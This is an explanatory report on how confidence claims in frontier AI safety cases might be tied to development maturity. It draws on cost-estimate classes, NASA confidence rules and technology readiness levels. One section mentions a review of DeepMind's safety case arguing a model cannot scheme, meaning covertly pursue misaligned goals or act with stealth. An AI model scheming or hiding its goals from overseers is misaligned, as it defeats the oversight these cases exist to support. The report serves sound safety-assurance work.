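# Matching the confidence claimed in AI safety cases to the maturity of a system's development

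## What is a safety case, and what does confidence in one mean?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other safety-critical industries, including aviation, railways and offshore energy, later adopted it. Since about 2024, developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, have also become interested in it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their published safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, researches them.

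A frontier developer may need a safety case while a model is still in training, while only its own staff use it, or once millions of people outside the company do. The evidence available differs greatly between these stages. Some other professions adjust their claims to reflect such differences. Cost engineers, for instance, attach a wider error range to an estimate made from a sketch than to one made from finished drawings. It is an open question whether frontier AI should have a comparable rule, with fixed classes that limit the confidence a developer may claim.

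In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which the developer writes a safety case before a major step, such as releasing a model. A reviewer, preferably independent, looks for faults, and a board or regulator then decides whether to go ahead. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A file of test results or a checklist of good practice cannot replace a safety case, because neither explains why its contents show that the system is safe enough.

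### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim is the statement a safety case argues for. The evidence is material that people can inspect, such as test results, expert reviews and incident logs. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is where most of the difficulty lies.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) works through an example about cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm, even without safeguards. The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support this claim, the developer looks for the easiest routes to serious harm. In one of them, the model helps a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model cannot help even that much,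 it is unlikely to enable anything more sophisticated. The developer cannot test this on a real power grid, so it uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak computer system to find a hidden string of text. The evidence is a set of scores showing that non-experts with the model's help still do worse than apprentices.

The argument infers from low scores that the model cannot do the exercises, then that it cannot carry out real attacks, and finally that the risk is acceptable. Each step depends on an assumption, such as that the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, or that the exercises resemble real attacks. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence. One example would be a finding that similar models fail short exercises but succeed at intrusions that take several days. The scores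 would still be accurate, but they would no longer support the claim that the model cannot carry out real attacks.

In 2024 developers relied largely on inability arguments, often without stating them explicitly. If a model does have the dangerous ability, developers must instead argue either that safeguards would stop the harm (a control argument) or that the model would reliably behave well despite the ability (a trustworthiness argument).

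### The bound in a claim and the confidence in it

The cyber claim treats the risk as either acceptable or not, but a claim can also include a number. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the developer must show that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That upper limit on risk is the claim's bound. Confidence is how sure the evidence entitles one to be that the claim is true, which can be much less sure than the development team feels.

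Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about safety-critical software. The first is whether a protection system will fail the next time it is needed, which a claim such as "it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands" describes. The second is whether the assessment behind that claim used complete data, true assumptions and correct reasoning. Further analysis can raise confidence in the claim without changing the system.

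*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates confidence in a claim with the example of a weather forecaster. If forecasts such as "It will be sunny tomorrow" have come true 19 times in 20, a listener can be 95% confident in the next one. The 95% describes the forecaster's record rather than the weather. Frontier developers have so far made few claims that anyone could score this way, so their confidence has to come mainly from the argument and evidence in each case.

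A developer might be 99% sure that one system's risk of causing harm in a year of use is below 1 in 100, and 60% sure that another's is below 1 in 10,000. The second claim has the tighter bound, but it leaves a 40% chance that the true risk is higher, by an unstated amount. Bloomfield and colleagues offer a worst-case reading, in which a system is certain to fail if the claim about it is false. On that reading, the overall chance of harm could be as high as about 2% for the first system and about 40% for the second. If the developer could also show that neither bound is wrong by more than a factor of 100, the first figure would stay at about 2%, but the second would fall to about 0.4%, making the second claim more reassuring. A board that hears only the bounds, or only the confidence figures, cannot tell which system to prefer.

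Buhl and colleagues say a safety case should explain, among other things, how confident the developer is, but practice has lagged behind. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue misaligned goals. The reviewers found no analysis of how much confidence the claims needed. They recommend asking developers how confident they are in the top claim, or at least which parts of the case they consider weakest. They add that a confidence assessment is normally most useful once the logic is sound and the developer has dealt with the defeaters. The DeepMind case had not reached that point, so the reviewers did not pursue the question further.

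### What a developer can know at each phase

The developer of a hypothetical Model M wants to claim that a year of use carries less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe incident, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a regional power grid. How much confidence the developer can have in this bound depends partly on M's development phase, meaning where the model stands between its first training run and wide release.

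| Phase | Who uses Model M | What the developer can newly learn | What remains hard to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers running tests | Scores of intermediate versions; trends from smaller models | Abilities that further training or better tools will bring out |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Behaviour on real work over long periods | How careless or hostile outsiders will use the model |
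| Limited release | Selected customers and outside testers | How safeguards hold up against people who did not design them | Rare events, and uses that the selected group never tries |
| General release | The public | Misuse and incidents at full scale | Very rare events; the effects of later updates |

Companies divide development into phases differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three headings: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The phases also overlap, since a company can keep training a model that its staff already use.

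Early in development, a safety case is harder to make for AI than for most engineered systems. The designer of an aircraft control system can argue from specifications before anything flies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand. Developers can still find unexpected problems in later phases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed, and that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

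Some evidence cannot exist before release. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can list novel kinds of cyberattack in advance, so for these their template relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case if one appears. The decision to release Model M would therefore rest in part on evidence that only its release can produce. Even a year without an incident would be weak evidence for a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000.

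The early phases may matter just as much. The AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. Model M's developer therefore needs some safety argument for the training phase, when it knows least. Feakins and colleagues go further, arguing that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system's retirement. They object that most safety cases for frontier AI amount to saying that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe because of design decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. They also criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that decisions at different stages are too closely connected to assess in isolation. To meet that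 objection, any scheme that sorts claims by phase must at least carry evidence and open doubts forward from one phase to the next.

### Three meanings of maturity

"Maturity" may mean the phase a system has reached. An outsider can check this fairly easily, because the phase depends on who has access to the model and on what terms.

Maturity may also refer to how complete, relevant, independently checked and predictive the evidence behind a claim is. This evidence maturity need not advance with the development phase. Model M could reach the public with little evidence except scores on puzzles, or it could undergo months of demanding outside tests while still in internal deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) judges a worked example, the RobotCorp case, too immature to support any estimate of confidence, partly because nobody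 had yet gathered the evidence for its newer branches. The case also borrows part of DeepMind's inability argument. An earlier analysis had found that the tests in that argument only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, such as the claim that the AI lacked top human-level stealth. More tests of the same sort might have added to the evidence without making it more relevant.

A third meaning concerns assurance methods, the techniques that turn evidence into a justified claim. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues left a numerical risk threshold out of their template because nobody could yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI, and they thought a number would suggest more rigour than the field had. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, continues.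 But it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The AI Security Institute likewise finds that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk.

Weak assessment methods limit the confidence a developer can justify in any model, whatever its phase. Even if Model M had two years of public use and excellent records, its developer might still lack an accepted way to use those records to support a claim of "less than 1 in 1,000". The methods could even become less adequate over time if new capabilities arrive faster than ways of assessing them.

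### Caps and floors

A rule could assign each model to a confidence class based on its development phase and the maturity of its evidence. The class would determine what kind of claim the developer may make and how strong it may be. No developer, regulator or researcher appears to have published a complete scheme of this kind for frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues observe that car and aircraft industry standards specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires, whereas frontier developers must decide for themselves how much is enough.

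Such a rule could be a claim cap, which forbids any claim stronger than a set limit in a given class, or a confidence floor, which forbids a decision from going ahead unless confidence reaches a set minimum. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss examples of both in connection with IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard sets a floor by requiring more than 70% confidence in data on hardware failure rates. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest something closer to a cap for arguments that rest mainly on expert judgement and on having followed the right process. Assessors would weaken the claim by two levels on the standard's scale, roughly a factor of 100, and perhaps limit what anyone can claim on that basis.

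The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about Model M. Suppose M is in internal deployment, where a cap forbids claiming any bound tighter than 1 in 100. The alternative rule, a floor, requires at least 95% confidence in whatever bound a decision needs. In the first case, the developer wants to give more of its staff access to M, which requires a bound of 1 in 100, and the evidence supports 80% confidence in that bound. The cap permits the claim, so the step can go ahead under that rule, but the floor blocks it because 80% is below the required 95%.

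Now suppose the developer wants to move straight to general release, which requires a bound of 1 in 1,000, and unusually thorough outside testing supports 97% confidence in that bound. The floor would allow the release, but the cap blocks it because a claim that strong isn't allowed for a model in internal deployment, whatever the confidence.

A cap does not prevent overconfidence below the limit, and a floor depends on the developer estimating confidence honestly and competently, which may not be possible with immature methods. An outsider can, however, check compliance with a cap without trusting the developer's probabilities.

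Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that the permitted claim could change over time. A system would start with a provisional safety rating that reflects the initial uncertainty, and assessors would raise the rating after a period of operation. The risk analysis would have to account for the greater risk during that first period. For Model M, the people at risk would include its early users and anyone else a severe incident could affect.

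## How do cost engineers tie claimed accuracy to project definition?

Cost engineers estimate what a plant, road or building will cost before construction begins. Their professional association, AACE International, sorts these estimates into five classes by how far the project's design has progressed. The class shows only how much information the estimator had, so the estimator must still analyse the project's own risks to find out how accurate the estimate is. The confidence classes sketched above for AI models would go further by limiting how strong a claim the developer may make.

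### The five classes

Christensen and Dysert (2011), in *Cost Estimate Classification System*, give this matrix for the process industries, which include chemical plants and oil refineries:

| Class | Share of full project definition | Typical purpose | Typical method | Low end of accuracy range | High end of accuracy range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–2% | Screening concepts | Scaling from the capacity of other plants, statistical models, judgement or analogy | −20% to −50% | +30% to +100% |
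| 4 | 1–15% | Feasibility study | Multiplying equipment costs by standard factors, or statistical models | −15% to −30% | +20% to +50% |
| 3 | 10–40% | Authorising or controlling a budget | Semi-detailed unit costs, priced by assembly | −10% to −20% | +10% to +30% |
| 2 | 30–75% | Controlling costs, or bidding | Detailed unit costs, with assumed quantities where the design is unfinished | −5% to −15% | +5% to +20% |
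| 1 | 65–100% | Checking another estimate, or bidding | Detailed unit costs and quantities | −3% to −10% | +3% to +15% |

An estimate's class depends only on the maturity of the documents that define the project. For Class 4, engineers should have issued process flow diagrams, which show the main equipment and how material moves through it. For Class 3, they should also have issued piping and instrumentation diagrams, which add the pipes, valves and controls. The percentages in the table are a rough guide to these milestones. An estimate based on an early sketch is Class 5 whether it took months or less than an hour to prepare.

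AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022) treats each class as a threshold. An estimate reaches Class 3, for example, only when all the key documents are ready, and there are no intermediate classes. If a few less critical documents lag behind, the estimator may call it "Class 3 with exceptions" and list them. Large programmes often combine projects at different stages. For road and rail, AACE International's *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020) usually gives the combined estimate the class of its least defined major part. A finished track design can't make up for a tunnel that has only a proposed route, because changes to the tunnel could force changes to the track.

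The accuracy ranges describe how much actual costs typically differ from an estimate that includes contingency, the money added to cover risk and uncertainty. Estimators usually set contingency so that the project has an even chance of costing less than that estimate. About 80% of actual costs should then fall between the low and high ends of the range.

Suppose a company expects the known items in a new chemical plant to cost $400 million and adds $100 million of contingency, for a total estimate of $500 million. If this is a Class 5 estimate, the widest range in the matrix runs from $250 million to $1 billion, and the narrowest from $400 million to $650 million. Later the engineers issue the piping diagrams, and the new Class 3 estimate also comes to $500 million. Its range might be as narrow as $450 million to $550 million, or as wide as $400 million to $650 million.

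The widest Class 3 range is therefore the same as the narrowest Class 5 range. Christensen and Dysert expect such overlaps. A company repeating a familiar plant, with good records of what the last one cost, may estimate the cost as accurately from a sketch as another company can from much fuller drawings of a plant that uses new technology.

If the wider Class 3 range applies to the $500 million plant, and its cost is as likely to fall below $500 million as above it, the company can be 50% confident that the plant will cost less than $500 million and 90% confident that it will cost less than $650 million. Both claims rest on the same drawings, so a board that wants more confidence can have it immediately by accepting a higher limit.

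### Why the class does not settle the accuracy

Accuracy also depends on factors such as unfamiliar technology, the plant's complexity, the quality of the cost data and the estimator's skill. AACE calls its scheme a guideline rather than a standard, but holds that only a project's own risk analysis can establish its accuracy range. It repeated this in the 2020 revision of its *Cost Estimate Classification System* for the process industries.

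The ranges also differ between industries. For ordinary buildings, *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Bredehoeft, 2012) uses the same percentages of project definition as the process-industry matrix, but the high end of a Class 5 range is only +30% to +50%, while a process plant's can reach +100%. The building figures apply only to repeatable kinds of building and exclude one-of-a-kind projects such as concert halls.

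People who use the classes often skip the risk analysis. Hollmann complains in *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* that many people misquote AACE as providing specific ranges, and that the belief in standard ranges often stops people from discussing the risks. The Canadian province of Alberta uses a closely related version of the classes, published by the standards body ASTM. In its July 2025 guide, *Classes of Construction Cost Estimates*, Alberta Infrastructure told project teams never to fix an accuracy range in advance, yet it gave the accuracy of a Class 4 estimate as "-20% to +30%". ASTM intends its classification to prevent people from misapplying and misrepresenting estimates, but they can easily quote a figure printed beside a class as though it came from an analysis of their project.

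### From four types to five classes

AACE's first guideline, from 1958, divided estimates into four types: order of magnitude, preliminary, definitive and detailed. It also stated that estimates become more accurate as the project becomes better defined.

In the 1990s, many companies in the process industries adopted stage gates, where managers review a project and decide whether to fund its next phase. The most common version had five phases of planning and design, so in 1997 AACE replaced its four types of estimate with five numbered classes to match. It dropped the old names because they wrongly implied that an estimate had a certain accuracy, use or method. It also replaced the fixed accuracy figures with the current spreads, since a copy of an existing plant is much easier to price than a new design.

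Under stage gates, a company releases money in proportion to what it knows and how much risk it will accept. A Class 5 estimate justifies only enough spending to develop the design to the next phase. AACE International says the decision to fund the whole project is usually made at Class 3, where most reasonably prudent managers would find the remaining uncertainty acceptable. Not all companies and governments follow this convention. Oil producers may commit full funding at Class 4 because they need to sign development agreements, while governments often wait for contractors' bids, at Class 2.

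AACE also allows for estimates that fit none of its five classes. Some long-range plans cover decades, during which the project will almost certainly change. If nobody will regularly update the estimate for such a plan, AACE recommends calling it "unclassified", or Class 10, and giving it no accuracy range.

### The RAND study of pioneer plants

By the late 1970s, companies had spent a decade raising their cost estimates for planned synthetic fuel plants. The US Department of Energy paid the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to find out why. RAND's first review, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), linked estimation errors to poor definition of the project, later changes to it and the amount of new technology it involved.

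Few synthetic fuel plants existed, so the main study used comparable chemical, oil and minerals plants. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected data from 34 companies on 44 plants in the United States and Canada. They had usable cost histories for 40 of these plants, with 106 estimates made at different stages. They compared each estimate with the plant's final cost, after removing the effects of inflation, new regulations, changes in the plant's planned output, and outside events such as strikes and bad weather.

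RAND numbered its classes in the opposite direction from AACE, starting with Class 0 for estimates made during research and development. The table gives each estimate as a percentage of the final cost.

| RAND class | Range the industry expected | Average found | Range within one standard deviation | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (earliest) | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% | 7 |
| 1 | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% | 18 |
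| 2 | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% | 30 |
| 3 | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% | 27 |
| 4 (latest) | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% | 24 |

Accuracy did improve with each class, as cost engineers believed. But the average estimate in all five classes was too low and fell outside the range the industry expected. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of actual cost, so plants cost roughly twice what was first estimated. Outside factors, including the inflation, regulation and bad luck that estimators often blamed, together explained only about a quarter of the total shortfall.

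The sample leaned towards large and innovative plants, so the averages are better evidence about pioneer plants than about the industry as a whole. The companies had the final say over which plants to include, though RAND asked them not to pick a plant merely because its costs had gone badly wrong. The figure for the earliest class is based on only seven estimates.

The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result. Their equation predicts the ratio of estimated to final cost from six terms:

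- It starts at 1.122.
- It subtracts 0.00297 for each percentage point of the estimated cost that goes on commercially unproven technology.
- It subtracts 0.02125 for each point on a 0–5 scale of trouble with impurities during development.
- It subtracts 0.01137 for each linked process step in the plant.
- It adds 0.00111 for each percentage point on a measure of how complete the estimate is.
- It subtracts 0.04011 for each point on a 2–8 scale of project definition, where 8 is the least defined. If the process is still in research and development, it subtracts 0.06361 instead.

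Two hypothetical plants each have a $500 million estimate, five process steps, a completeness score of 33% and a definition score of 6. Plant A uses only proven technology and had no trouble with impurities. Plant B's process is still in development, half of its estimated cost is for unproven technology, and its impurity score is 3. The equation predicts that A's estimate will cover about 86% of the final cost, and B's only about 51%. A would cost about $580 million and B about $985 million, although the two projects are equally well defined.

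The equation explained 83% of the variation in the ratio, and its predictions were within 15 percentage points for 100 of the 106 estimates. The researchers had built the equation from these same estimates, so it would probably be less accurate for new plants. Merrow and colleagues advised companies to fit a similar equation to their own records. They also warned that if the method caught on, an estimator might use it to add contingency, and a reviewer who did not know this might apply the same correction again.

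All the factors in the equation can be measured early in a project, which helps with planning but also suggests that a class based on definition alone leaves out information the estimator already has. A later study, *Predicting Accuracy of Early Cost Estimates Using Factor Analysis and Multivariate Regression*, reached a similar result with different factors. Basic process design mattered most to accuracy, followed by the team's experience and cost information, and then the time allowed to prepare the estimate. Neither the team's experience nor the time allowed affects an estimate's AACE class.

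The RAND researchers also found that the industry used ranges inconsistently. Some authors seemed to mean that every actual cost would fall inside the range, while others meant 95%, 90% or 80% of them. Few had derived the figure from experience. A range has no definite meaning without a confidence level. Rothwell's *Cost Contingency as the Standard Deviation of the Cost Estimate* shows how to calculate an estimate's standard deviation, a measure of its spread, from the range and the confidence level. If errors follow the normal bell curve, a range of ±10% at 80% confidence implies a standard deviation of about 7.8%. The same range at 95% confidence is a much stronger claim, implying a standard deviation of about 5.1%.

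### Do actual costs fall inside the ranges?

John Hollmann, a cost engineer who has contributed to many of AACE's recommended practices, has repeatedly compared its accuracy ranges with actual costs. Drawing on his own and others' research, he reports that the typical large project in the chemical process industries costs 21% more than its approved budget, which already includes contingency, and that one in ten overruns by more than 70%.

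Companies typically approve these projects when they are somewhat better defined than Class 4 requires. Actual costs ran from about 10% below budget to 70% above it, but the high end of a Class 4 range is at most +50%. Only about one project in ten should exceed the high end, so the ranges as companies use them are too optimistic.

This could be because the uncertainty is greater than the ranges allow, or because companies start from budgets that are too low. Hollmann finds strong evidence of low budgets. These projects needed 31% contingency on average to have an even chance of staying within budget, but companies typically allowed 5–10%. Roughly calculated, if every budget had been 21% higher, actual costs would have run from about 26% below budget to 40% above it. That fits within the widest Class 4 range of −30% to +50%, but is still too wide for Class 3. AACE's ranges assume that companies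 set contingency realistically, and much of the mismatch in these data comes from companies setting it too low.

Hydropower projects show a similar spread of actual costs and a similar shortfall in contingency. Hollmann, Bali and colleagues (2014) examined 24 Canadian projects completed between 1974 and 2014, which cost from C$50 million to C$3.6 billion in 2012 prices. They concluded that contingency was too low and that AACE's hydropower ranges were too narrow. More realistic contingency would correct the shortfall but would not widen the ranges.

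Small projects tend to err in the other direction. Managers at an operating plant may have many short projects and little time to argue for extra money, so they pad each budget. Hollmann warns that the organisations with the most predictable costs often get them by overfunding projects and then spending the surplus. On average they may spend 5–20% more than organisations that are less predictable but more disciplined. A good record of staying within the claimed range can therefore come from generous budgets rather than good estimates.

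Incentives help explain both patterns. An estimator whose high figure stops a large project may damage their career, and in a slow economy the whole team may lose their jobs. On small projects, managers have more to fear from an overrun. In *Estimate Accuracy*, Hollmann (2012) reviews more than 50 years of research and accuses many cost engineers of going along with management's biases by using unreliable risk analysis methods.

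Line-item ranging is one of the methods Hollmann rejects. The team gives each item in the estimate a low and a high cost, and a computer combines them in thousands of random trials to produce a range for the whole project. The team never links the costs to particular risks, such as a new process that might fail, so the result is less rigorous than it looks. According to research he cites, the method produces about 9% contingency, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, whatever the project's risks. A company using it could follow AACE's advice to analyse each project's risks and still get nearly the same contingency every time.

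### NASA's minimum confidence

AACE lets managers decide how much confidence they need before funding a project, but NASA sets a minimum. Since 2009, NASA policy has required large projects to calculate a joint cost and schedule confidence level, the probability that a project will finish both within a given budget and by a given date. The minimum is normally 70% and applies at Key Decision Point C, between preliminary design and full development, when NASA formally commits to a cost and schedule. The deciding official can accept a lower level if they record the reason.

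To calculate the figure, analysts attach costs to the tasks in the project's schedule, add the uncertainties and known risks, and simulate the project thousands of times. Suppose that in 10,000 simulations a mission stays within budget 7,800 times and launches on time 8,000 times, but does both only 7,000 times. Its joint confidence level is 70%. Reporting separate figures of 78% for budget and 80% for schedule would make the plan look safer than it is.

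This rule sets a minimum confidence level but doesn't limit the budget or schedule. A project at 55% can reach 70% by reducing its risks, simplifying its design, or asking for more money and time. If it asks for more, officials have to decide whether the mission is still worth doing at that price.

Auditors have found the process useful but dependent on the information projects supply. NASA's Inspector General concluded in 2015 that it could not solve the agency's cost and schedule problems by itself. In 2011, for example, NASA gave the James Webb Space Telescope a new budget of about $8.8 billion and a launch date of October 2018, with a joint confidence level of 66%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected in 2012 that the analysts had used a summary schedule with too little detail to show how risks affected critical activities, which weakened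 the case for the 66% figure. The telescope launched in December 2021, and its cost had risen to about $9.7 billion.

The overrun does not prove that 66% was wrong, since that figure left about one chance in three of missing the targets. To test such figures, an auditor needs results from many projects. If 20 projects each had a true 70% chance of meeting their targets, and their results were independent, about 14 should succeed. Eight or fewer would succeed in only about one in 200 such groups, so a result that poor would be good evidence of overconfidence.

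### What depends on past outcomes

An estimator can assign an AACE class without knowing how any earlier project turned out, because the class requires only a list of documents and a standard for when each is ready. Stage gates don't require that knowledge either, nor does the rule that a programme takes the class of its least defined major part. People can agree on these in advance and check whether a project complies.

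The accuracy ranges need much more evidence. For well-studied industries, especially the process industries, AACE International can draw on extensive research into actual costs. For others, it relies mainly on agreement among the experts who reviewed the ranges. Both kinds of range appear in similar tables, so readers cannot tell from the numbers alone how much evidence supports them.

Good records take time and money to assemble and are easy to lose. The companies in the RAND study spent an average of six months and $10,000 per plant assembling their data, and the researchers still had to leave out 14 of 58 plants because key information was missing. Hollmann, in *Effective Cost Estimating & Risk Quantification*, says that a database of past projects may take three years to build and that most attempts fail because organisations change and managers lose patience. Besides final costs, the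 database must contain the estimates made at each phase and the risks present at the time, or nobody can work out why an estimate was wrong.

Hollmann uses such records mainly for risks that affect a whole project, such as poor definition or new technology. Records of individual events, such as a late delivery, are usually too sparse, so analysts simulate their effects using probabilities supplied by the project team. NASA's method also relies heavily on simulation, so a project can report 70% confidence before anyone knows how often estimates made at that level have proved right. A frontier AI developer could list the required documents today, but it would need a comparable record of outcomes to justify percentages like AACE's.

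## What do readiness levels and assurance levels measure?

Cost engineers can assign an AACE class by checking which design documents exist. Moving a technology up the readiness scale requires more than documents, because its developers must make it work under more realistic conditions. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces the scale to NASA in the 1970s, where researchers and mission planners disagreed about what counted as proof that a technology was ready. The US Department of Defense has required the levels in its new procurement programmes since 2001, and companies in oil, power and electronics also use them.

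AI researchers have since adapted the levels to machine learning, and others have proposed separate levels for audits of AI companies. None of these scales limits the risk a developer may claim, but some separate how good a system is from how well its quality is known. A confidence class would have to do the same.

### NASA's nine levels

Each readiness level is defined by what the developers have built and the environment in which it has worked. The table summarises the hardware criteria in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, which also gives similar criteria for software.

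| Level | What the developers must have shown | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic scientific principles, in a peer-reviewed publication | On paper |
| 2 | A possible use, with an account of its feasibility and benefit | On paper |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical functions | Analysis, modelling and laboratory demonstrations |
| 4 | A rough version of the component works | Laboratory |
| 5 | A more realistic version of the component works | Relevant environment |
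| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype of the system or a subsystem works | Relevant environment |
| 7 | A high-fidelity prototype works | Actual operating environment, on the ground, in the air or in space |
| 8 | The final product passes its tests in its final configuration | Tests and analysis for the intended environment |
| 9 | The final product has done its job | A real mission |

A relevant environment reproduces the conditions of real use that most threaten the technology. A camera for a Mars lander might reach level 4 on a laboratory bench, level 5 in a chamber that imitates Martian cold and dust, and level 9 only after it has sent back pictures from Mars.

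The definitions leave room for dispute. NASA's page defines level 6 as a demonstration in an "operational environment", but its description of the hardware for that level, like the agency's engineering handbook, mentions only a relevant environment. The difference matters in US defence because, by law, a major programme may not enter full development until an official certifies, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment.

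Even level 9 is weak evidence about rare failures. A technology can reach it after one successful mission, and one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

### Do mature technologies keep programmes on budget?

The best-known evidence for readiness levels comes from US weapons programmes. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 62 of them, with a total investment of more than $950 billion. GAO counted a programme as mature if all its critical technologies had worked in a realistic environment (roughly level 7) before development began. It then compared each programme's costs and schedule with the first full estimate.

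| Average change from the first full estimate | Mature at the start | Immature at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by programme size | +2.6% | +32.3% |
| Development cost, each programme counted equally | +7% | +56% |
| Cost per unit acquired, weighted by programme size | Less than +1% | +30% |
| Cost per unit acquired, each programme counted equally | +21% | +31% |
| Delay | Less than 1 month | More than 20 months |

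The Pentagon's standard was one step lower and required only a demonstration in a relevant environment. Development costs grew by about 8.4% on average in programmes that met it. These include programmes that also met GAO's standard, so average cost growth must have been higher than 8.4% in those that met only the Pentagon's.

These differences are large, but they depend on a small number of mature programmes. Only 16% of programmes started with fully mature technology, which would be about ten if GAO had data on all 62. For cost per unit, the gap between the two groups also shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 10 when each programme is weighted equally. Programmes that can rely on proven technology are also probably less ambitious, so their costs might have grown less anyway.

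GAO's *TRA Guide*, a 2020 manual on readiness assessments, gives four examples from an earlier report. The Comanche helicopter began with technologies at readiness levels 3 to 5, and its costs grew by 101%. The costs of an anti-tank weapon that began at levels 2 and 3 grew by 88%. Neither a Hughes satellite, whose solar array was at level 6, nor a Jaguar car, whose electronics were at level 8, had any cost growth or delay. GAO adds that the Comanche's troubles had many causes, including changes to its scope and funding.

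Fahimian and Behdinan, two engineers at the University of Toronto, cite a 2009 analysis which found that the satellite's solar array lost power in orbit after launches between 1999 and 2001. Insurance claims on six spacecraft came to $1.04 billion. The technology had been mature enough to keep development on budget but not to work reliably in space, and a safety case is about whether a system works reliably in use.

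Other studies have mixed results. Koschnick, Plack and White found that science and technology programmes, which do the early research that supplies later weapons projects, were less likely to run late if their technology was mature, but more likely to have above-average cost growth. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 37 weapon systems in which guidance on technology maturity had a significant effect on schedule overruns, and another study that found no significant link between holding a formal readiness assessment and programme performance. Mature technology may well help a programme, but assessing its maturity does not seem to be enough.

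A legal requirement covers major programmes, but many others start with immature technologies. GAO reported in 2026 that, across several annual assessments, almost half the programmes on a faster Pentagon pathway had done so.

### Where the levels mislead

The nine readiness levels only rank technologies by maturity. Fahimian and Behdinan (2017) point out in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design* that letters would do just as well as numbers. Level 8 is more mature than level 2, but not four times as mature. The steps between levels are also uneven. In NASA's records for seven aeronautics technologies, moving from level 5 to level 6 took six years for a fibre seal and about ten weeks for a carbon thermal barrier. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) likewise report in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* that the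 steps are unequal and vary between technologies.

This makes averages unreliable. Suppose one system has parts at levels 9 and 3, and another has two parts at level 7. Their averages are 6 and 7, so the second system seems more mature. If NASA had numbered its top level 20 instead of 9, the order of the levels would be the same, but the first system would average 11.5 and seem more mature. A company would make the same mistake if it averaged the confidence classes of several claims about an AI model.

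Some defence programmes nevertheless adopted a "system readiness level", which combines ratings of a system's parts with ratings of the connections between them by matrix multiplication. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, calls these operations "meaningless" for ordinal data and warns that the score could harm a system's development. Engineers at the tractor maker John Deere tried the method but abandoned it because the mathematics did not work.

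Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff about readiness levels at seven organisations, including John Deere, NASA, BP and Google. A common complaint was that assessors rate components separately, although many failures occur where components meet. The usual remedy is to give the whole system the level of its lowest-rated part, much as AACE does with the least defined part of a programme. A BP manager described how this can exaggerate a problem. New outlet valves put an entire blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, at level 3, although a quick test in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to level 5.

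Reusing a component causes similar problems. Under NASA's guidance, a component that has already flown keeps level 9 only if engineers use an identical unit in an identical configuration and environment. Otherwise it can fall as low as level 5. But NASA's staff had not settled whether replacing one small part should lower the level of a whole vehicle. *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up survey in which people who use the scale ranked problems of system complexity like these as the most critical.

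Self-assessment is another weakness. The people who know a technology best often have to rate it, and they may want funding or want to avoid scrutiny. A John Deere manager said that whoever favours a technology will always rate it higher than everyone else. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, reviewers who had read the same definition still disagreed about whether a level required a physical test or only a simulation. GAO recommends an independent assessment team and warns that contractors may be especially optimistic before they win a contract.

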